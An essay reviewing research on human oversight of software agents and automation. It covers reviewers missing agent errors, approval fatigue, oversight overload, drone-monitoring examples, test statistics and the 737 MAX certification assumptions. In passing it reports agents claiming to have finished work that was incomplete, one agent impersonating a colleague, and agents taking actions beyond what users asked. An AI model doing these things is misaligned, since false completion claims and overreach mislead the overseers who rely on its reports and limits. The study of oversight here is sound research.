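Drone operators often lack the data that would reveal a problem. People who supervise software agents usually have a record of the agent's steps, called a trace, but it may be too long to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem with an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

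In the first study, one task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Many participants found the trace wordy and repetitive.

The second study tested shorter displays. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without revealing that it misread the price there.

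For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Participants who spotted a wrong answer averaged 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the sample was so small that the true gain could be zero. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful.

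The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because false alarms fell from two to none. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6.

Sometimes the person lacks the information needed to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, because such requests show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. An operator who can see a battery's charge but not the parcel's weight has the same problem.

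People supervising software agents may lack a clear standard of correctness, a problem with no close parallel in the battery example. Aquarium tickets cost different amounts on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. In another task, one of these three asked for all of a website's tuna appetizers, got five of the six, and decided that this was probably good enough. If people settle on a standard only after seeing the result, researchers cannot say in advance what would count as a hit. The third study used tasks with one right answer, so its hit rate does not reflect this difficulty.

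The information obstacle therefore applies to software agents too, and the evidence for it is direct, though it comes from small groups.

### Errors that enter early and show late

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. Typically, the error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, the error would occur at about step 9, and the result would look wrong roughly 33 steps later.

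In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually did not act on it. An AI model did the analysis, and no people supervised the runs. The figures therefore suggest that there was often time to catch the error, but they don't show whether a person would have caught it. The sample also excludes runs where an agent corrected its own error and succeeded.

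One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account Alex Turner, sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. A supervisor who checked on it at almost any time could have redirected it, whereas the operator with the draining drone battery had four minutes to act.

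The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they lost little by waiting for the result. Not checking during the run is riskier when a task takes hours. A year later, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The answers were self-reported, and "watching" could mean anything from following every step to glancing at the screen now and then.

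Undoing an agent's work is often not enough to correct an error. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone. If the agent needs approval for these, it waits as long as the person takes to decide. Without that requirement, the person may have no time to intervene. None of these studies measured how quickly people can stop an agent before it does lasting harm, so the claim that they face a strict time limit, as pilots do, is still an inference from aviation and driving.

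### When agents produce more than people can check

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow.

In an invented example, an agent finishes a piece of code every 20 minutes and a proper review takes 15. One developer can keep up with one agent but not with two, which would create 30 minutes of reviewing every 20 minutes. Corrections add more reviewing. The developers in the interview study felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. If half of the pieces need one fix and a second full review, the average review time per piece rises to 22.5 minutes, and the developer can't keep up with even one agent.

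In the queueing model, an overloaded drone operator keeps falling further behind. A developer can avoid this by giving the agent less to do, and unreviewed code does no harm until somebody uses it. But developers may be tempted to review faster instead. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. Half of the respondents said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

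Dhanorkar and colleagues describe shortcuts developers take. Some assume the agent did what its plan said, or take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Others skim, or trust the agent when they don't know the subject. Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good, but developers who trust an agent because they don't know the programming language are checking least where mistakes would be hardest to spot.

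Reviewing AI output in office work can also overload people. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers ran the workshops to collect ideas for better displays, so they did not report what share of the marking errors participants caught.

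Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load per person and pausing less important agents when the load exceeds it. This is sensible, but they have no measurements showing what the maximum should be. A researcher could find out by having people supervise one, two or four agents and counting the errors they miss. For now, the evidence that taskload limits the supervision of software agents comes mainly from developers' self-reports.

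### Approval fatigue

When an AI agent asks for permission too often, the person supervising it can stop examining the requests closely. Researchers call this approval fatigue.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

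Some people turn off approval requests altogether. In 80 of the file reports described earlier, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched to a mode that allows every action. Otherwise, they would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. At 15 seconds each, 200 requests would take 50 minutes.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the requests it makes. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, because if only one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect monitor would approve 99%. Moray's objection to the research on complacency applies here too, since skimming requests that are nearly always harmless may be a good use of time.

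A better test is whether people refuse the requests they should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The experiment compared approving each action, leaving approval to an automated reviewer, and setting standing rules in advance. The standing rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of these rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day. According to Salerno and colleagues, a human explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. Fatigue may explain this, but participants may also have misunderstood the requests or seen no harm in them.

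People who check one thing carefully may not check another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review.

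Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

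### Confident reviewers and hidden bugs

The most detailed evidence on missed errors comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python programs. Two programs were correct, two had a bug that made an automatic check fail, and two had a bug that the check missed. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

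Participants usually noticed the bugs that made the check fail. They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden bugs for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Number of hidden bugs |
|---|---|
| All cases | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the automatic check | 65 |
| Participant examined something relevant to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence of the bug | 35 |
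| Participant recognized the bug | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two bugs by a different route.)

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the bug. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then recognize that any result other than zero was wrong. People usually missed bugs because they checked the wrong thing, and less often because they did not check. In five cases, they had evidence of a bug in front of them but did not understand it.

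The share of hidden bugs that participants fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. When they missed a bug, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the bug, so it was a very poor indicator of whether the code worked.

The time participants spent on each task was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the hidden bug and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into making the fix, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewing finds more bugs.

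The results also support Woods's argument that a person needs expertise to know when to overrule a machine. The six beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden bugs and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants learned their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden bugs they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Feedback may have helped, as it did in Mackworth's clock test, but practice may have helped too. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the effect may not be real.

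### Rare failures and fading skills

Four of the six programs in that experiment had bugs, so it cannot show how people behave when failures are rare. In everyday use, agents still make plenty of mistakes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The aviation research on complacency concerns much more reliable machines. If agents become more reliable, their supervisors may well check less and miss a larger share of the remaining errors, but this prediction comes from other kinds of automation.

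The vigilance decrement is probably less relevant, because a bug stays in the code until somebody removes it. A tired reviewer may still review code poorly, but none of these experiments followed people through a full working day.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who let agents do the work gradually become worse supervisors, because they get less practice in the thinking that supervision requires. This argument follows Bainbridge's from 1983. They add that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers use people's approvals to train later models.

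This position paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Its evidence for lost skills includes studies of automation in general and of people writing essays with AI. To test the claim on agents, researchers would have to follow developers for months and compare those who delegate most of their coding with those who still write their own code.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. In an interview before the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a regular AI user said that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate supervisors and protect their skills. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, which would give up some of the time that the agents save.

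## How should a monitoring design be tested if some misses are expected?

Before testing a monitor, designers have to choose between the two criteria that Neogi and colleagues distinguish. One is whether the process can meet an operational objective, such as a drone having enough energy to finish its trip. The other is whether the process matches an idealized model, such as the battery having the planned charge.

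The same monitor response can be correct under the process model and wrong under the objective. A company plans to charge every drone to 80% before departure, and its monitor reports any drone below that level. (The drone figures in this section are invented.) One drone is at 74% before a short trip that needs 40%. The monitor reports it, which is a hit under the process model but a false alarm under the objective. Another drone has the planned 80%, but a headwind and a heavy parcel mean its trip needs 85%. The monitor reports nothing, which is a correct pass under the process model but a miss under the objective.

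Over 1,000 departures, the results might look like this:

| | Below 80%, reported | 80% or more, not reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough energy for the trip** | 35 | 955 |
| **Not enough energy** | 5 | 5 |

The monitor is perfect when judged against the process model, because it reports all 40 undercharged drones and no others. But judged against the objective, it catches only five of the ten drones that cannot finish, a hit rate of 50%, and raises 35 false alarms.

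The design should be judged by the objective, which is whether the drones arrive, because that is what customers and people on the ground care about. This is hard to score because once an operator holds a drone back, nobody finds out whether it would have finished. A drone that lands with 1% of its charge also counts as a success, even though a slightly stronger wind would have brought it down. Comparing each battery's charge with the plan is easier, and departures are common enough to count. Reporting both scores makes sense because a disagreement between them can reveal a bad plan. Here, five drones had all the charge the plan required and still could not finish.

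People may also disagree about who sets the standard. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks whether the system being judged includes people and organizations, and whether evaluators, courts or society decide that it has failed. A system can fall short even when every component meets its specification. Chiou gives the example of hospitals, where combining several health monitoring devices can lead to alarm fatigue and medical errors. Testing each device separately would not reveal this problem.

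### What a test should report

Tests need to measure more than the number of successful deliveries. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for US military testers, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) warn that mission outcomes alone cannot reveal a team's vulnerabilities, because a person or machine may perform poorly without spoiling the result. They want testers to measure the team's capabilities, how its members interact during the mission, and the mission's outcome.

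For a monitor, the interaction includes the timing of its checks. In the earlier battery-charging example, readings from good and faulty batteries differed more as departure approached, so later checks were more accurate. But an operator who waits until the last moment to check may be busy then, and the drone may leave unchecked. The table also includes this risk.

| Time of check | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Checks finished before the drone leaves | Faults caught in time |
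|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes before departure | 84% | 16% | 99% | 83% |
| 2 minutes before | 95% | 5% | 92% | 87% |
| At departure | 98% | 2% | 80% | 78% |

Someone who looked only at the hit rate would choose the check at departure, which catches the fewest faults in time.

The report should also state how much of the operator's time the checks take and how much information other people have to supply. If each of 60 checks requires other team members to provide the parcel's weight, the wind and the battery's age, they have to pass on 180 pieces of information. The testers should also record how the operator's other work went during the test, since a monitor may do well by neglecting it.

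Finally, the testers should follow each detection to its outcome. An operator may spot a weak battery and then hold the wrong drone, or a technician may replace the battery with another weak one. If the team catches 87% of faults in time and 95% of its interventions work, it corrects about 83% of all faults.

### What each method can show

In a computational simulation, researchers can run the same day twice, once with the monitor and once without it. They can then see whether a drone that the monitor held back would have finished its trip, which they can't observe in real operations. They can also change one factor at a time, as the Penn State group did with the timing of checks and the distribution of data. However, the simulated operators make only the kinds of mistakes that were programmed into the simulation.

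Engineers can also use formal verification to prove that a property holds in every case their model allows, not just in the cases they run. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes how a team led by Collins Aerospace modeled a pilot and an autonomous copilot this way, including faults such as a delayed response from the pilot. Such a proof depends on its assumptions about people. For example, if the model allows a delay of up to ten seconds, the proof does not cover a pilot who takes fifteen.

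Experiments show what people do, but they usually take place in a simulator. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied a Norwegian course for military drone operators that combined simulator training with real flights. They point out that the simulator lacked social and emotional stress, realistic adverse conditions and real time pressure, so teamwork learned there may not carry over to live operations.

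Field data come from real faults and real operators, but misses are easy to overlook. Suppose operators catch 90 of 100 weak batteries, and only one of the ten they miss causes visible trouble. The company's records will show 90 catches and one failure, an apparent hit rate of 99%. To find the other nine misses, somebody would have to test a sample of batteries after their flights, including ones nobody had reported.

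Neogi and colleagues recommend starting field use in settings such as firefighting or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk also stand to gain a lot. They want companies to plan data collection so that it can reveal problems before an accident or even a near miss.

### Finding out what to test

Researchers normally choose which faults to include in a simulation or experiment, so they might leave out some dangerous situations. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding those situations. It treats safety as a problem of control rather than of reliable parts, because an accident can happen when every part works but somebody gives the wrong command or none at all.

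The analysts begin by defining the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command "hold this drone", they might list these cases:

- The operator does not hold a drone with a weak battery.
- The operator holds a sound drone on a landing pad that another drone urgently needs.
- The operator sends the command after the drone has taken off.
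- The operator releases the drone before a technician has changed its battery.

The last step is to work out how each case could happen. In the final case, the technician may have reported finishing a battery change on a different drone. No part has broken, and the operator detected the fault correctly, so a test of detection alone would score this as a hit.

In ordinary STPA, analysts consider one controller's commands at a time, but problems in a team often come from a combination of commands from several controllers. Researchers at MIT developed an extension, STPA-Teaming, to find these problems. According to Neogi and colleagues, analysts using it look systematically for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. At a change of shift, for example, drone 12 may go unwatched because the outgoing operator believes the incoming one has taken it over, while the incoming operator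 believes the outgoing one still has it.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two operators with four commands each, where each command is either given or not, already produce 256 combinations. The MIT researchers therefore use an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level before the analysts examine the dangerous ones in detail. They also classified 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to involve more of the complex kinds of shared control. The sample came mostly from the research literature on teaming, so it may not represent the industry.

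The Iowa State group's extension, STPA+, deals with errors in the model that engineers verify. Engineers can prove that a design satisfies its safety constraints, but the design may still be unsafe if the constraints are wrong. STPA+ has separate methods for wrong constraints, process models that leave out necessary limits, and badly designed controllers. In the battery example, "never depart below 70%" is the wrong constraint if some trips need 75%. A model in which the gauge is always right leaves out the fault that brought down the drone at Ledbury. A controller is badly designed if it asks a busy operator for approval but lets the drone depart when there is no answer.

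Stensrud and colleagues applied another version, STPA-Coordination, to the Norwegian course, where trainees managed up to three drones and switched between planning the mission and operating the aircraft. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, and alerts about new detections sometimes overwhelmed them. The analysis centers on two sessions on one day, and strong gusts interrupted one of them, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

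*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a similar search that starts from each point where a person and a machine exchange information. Its worked example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The recommendation could be sound but take too long to understand. Controllers might then start to ignore the system, or follow it without understanding it. Designers who saw this possibility early would know to measure how long controllers take to understand a recommendation, as well as whether it is right.

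These analyses show which situations testers should create, but they don't produce a miss rate. To get one, testers have to create those situations often enough to count the misses.

### The statistics of rare failures

An operator who catches 300 weak batteries in 300 independent trials has not shown that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

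If the miss rate were 1%, a run of 300 trials without a miss would happen only about 5% of the time, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. Testers who see such a run can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but they cannot claim a much lower limit. In general, after *n* trials without a miss, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single miss in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

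Only trials with a fault count toward this total, because a sound battery has no fault to miss. If one departure in 60 involves a degraded battery, a company needs about 18,000 departures to collect 300 real cases. It will have plenty of data on false alarms long before then.

Comparing two designs takes even more cases. Testers would need about 490 faults for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in the hit rate from 84% to 90%. Many monitoring experiments have been far too small for this, so a finding of "no significant difference" between two displays may be very weak evidence that they are equally effective.

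The trials also have to be independent. Ten operators who face 30 faults each provide weaker evidence about the overall miss rate than 300 operators who face one each. If one operator in 20 habitually skips checks and misses half of all faults, a sample of ten operators has a 60% chance of including none of them. The test could then end without a miss even though the company's overall miss rate was at least 2.5%.

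Faults are also much more common in the laboratory than at work. Testers can recalculate the share of alarms that are real for a lower fault rate, but they cannot correct the hit rate this way, because it tends to fall when people rarely see a fault. A hit rate measured with a fault every few minutes probably overestimates the hit rate in a job with one fault a year.

The opposite approach is to give each participant a single unexpected failure. This is more realistic, but it works only once per person, because someone who has just seen the automation fail will expect it to fail again. Testing 300 unexpected failures therefore requires 300 participants. Foroughi and colleagues tested only 73 and observed a rate of 34%, so the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 45%.

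A company could avoid some of these problems by hiding simulated faults in ordinary shifts. One a month for each of 25 operators would provide 300 cases a year under real working conditions. However, the drills would change those conditions. If an operator would otherwise meet one real fault a year, monthly drills would make faults 13 times as frequent, and operators may watch more closely. The measured hit rate would then apply only while the drills continued, which might be a good reason to continue them.

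### What certification assumes about pilots

Airliner certification has long depended on people to detect and correct failures. Neogi and colleagues summarize two US rules for large airplanes. The first, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires designers to limit how often equipment failures endanger the aircraft, and to alert the crew to failures so that it can correct them. The second, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. It also requires designers to enable crews to manage their own errors, as far as practicable. Both rules are based on the traditional arrangement in which the pilot uses the aircraft as a tool.

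The functional hazard analysis mentioned earlier, also called a functional hazard assessment, is part of ARP4761A, an industry standard that engineers use to show compliance with section 25.1309. *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment* describes the analysis as mainly the work of experts. They assign each failure a severity class, based partly on how they expect the crew to respond, and the class determines how strict the safety requirements are. If the experts are too optimistic about the crew, they can put a failure in too mild a class, and the engineers will then build in too little protection.

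This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor could set it off. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

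That classification depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would readily recognize the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and follow the memorized procedure.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore did not feel the control column shake to warn of a stall or see alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, which are other effects of such a reading.

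Pilots on real flights faced all of these at once. On October 29, 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing a similar fault apparently used the switches that disconnect the electric trim. The nose was still trimmed too far down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were later back on. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

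A different Lion Air crew had flown the first aircraft the day before with the same sensor fault. They worked out that the trim was moving by itself, switched it off and landed safely. The fault was therefore survivable, but this crew hadn't responded as Boeing assumed either. The captain had switched the trim back on to see what would happen, and the crew had worked through three checklists.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. A test of a monitor should therefore simulate the cause of a problem and let all its symptoms appear. An operator who responds well to a single battery warning may do much worse when the same electrical fault also weakens the control link and sets off a navigation alert. In both accidents, the crew noticed that something was pushing the nose down, so a test also has to follow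 what happens after detection.

We cannot estimate from three flights how often crews would fail, especially since we know about two of them because they crashed. But the three flights are enough to refute the assumption that trained pilots will reliably respond promptly and correctly.

### What has changed since

In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

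Standards bodies are still working on the guidance, which appears to be unpublished. SAE's report AIR7127, on human considerations in functional hazard assessments, existed as a draft in 2024, according to Neogi and colleagues. SAE is preparing it with the European standards organization EUROCAE, which calls its version ER-041. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the document as in development. The responsible group's web page, *WG-63 SG-2*, gave a target publication date of June 30, 2026, but still listed the document as a draft in July.

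The same annual report also lists AIR6913, a joint document on using STPA in civil aircraft development, as unfinished. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment*, presents AIR6913 as a supplement for companies that already use ARP4761A.

Regulators and manufacturers have made some progress. The FAA amended section 25.1309 in August 2024, in a rule that also discusses NTSB recommendations (Federal Register, 2024). FlightGlobal reported that Europe's aviation regulator has proposed a structured method for validating what designers assume about crews, including how crews recognize and diagnose a failure. The *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page of GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, lists a 2024 guide to predicting crew errors and a 2025 guide to choosing representative pilots for tests. The choice of pilots matters because a manufacturer's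 own test pilots may handle a surprise better than an average airline crew.

### How many misses are acceptable

A miss is more acceptable when faults are rare, when something else is likely to prevent the accident, and when the accident would do little harm. If *F* is the number of faults per year, *D* the chance that the other defenses fail, *S* the chance that the resulting crash injures someone, and *A* the number of injuries per year that the company and its regulator will accept, then

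acceptable miss rate = *A* / (*F* × *D* × *S*)

Consider a company with 100,000 departures a year, of which 100 involve a battery too weak for the trip. If the operator misses one, the drone's software detects the falling voltage and lands it safely nine times out of ten, so *D* is 0.1. One crash in 50 injures someone, so *S* is 0.02. The regulator accepts one injury per century, or 0.01 a year. The acceptable miss rate is

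0.01 / (100 × 0.1 × 0.02) = 5%

Testers could support that figure with 59 independent trials and no misses. Without the automatic landing, *D* would be 1 and the acceptable miss rate would fall to 0.5%, which would take about 600 trials without a miss to support. A second defense therefore raises the acceptable miss rate and greatly reduces the number of trials needed to show that the monitor meets it.

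The company must also be able to afford the false alarms. If it checks batteries five minutes before departure, when *d′* is 2, catching 95% of the weak ones means wrongly holding back 36% of the drones with sound batteries, or about 36,000 a year. If it checks at departure, when *d′* is 4, the same hit rate produces about 900 false alarms a year. The earlier check could meet the safety target but produce enough false alarms to ruin the business.

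The formula also assumes that the operator and the landing software fail independently. Suppose two of the 100 weak batteries each year have faulty sensors that give both the operator and the software a false reading. Those two drones will crash however carefully the operator checks. Since one crash in 50 causes an injury, they will cause an average of 0.04 injuries a year, four times the limit, even if the operator catches every other weak battery.
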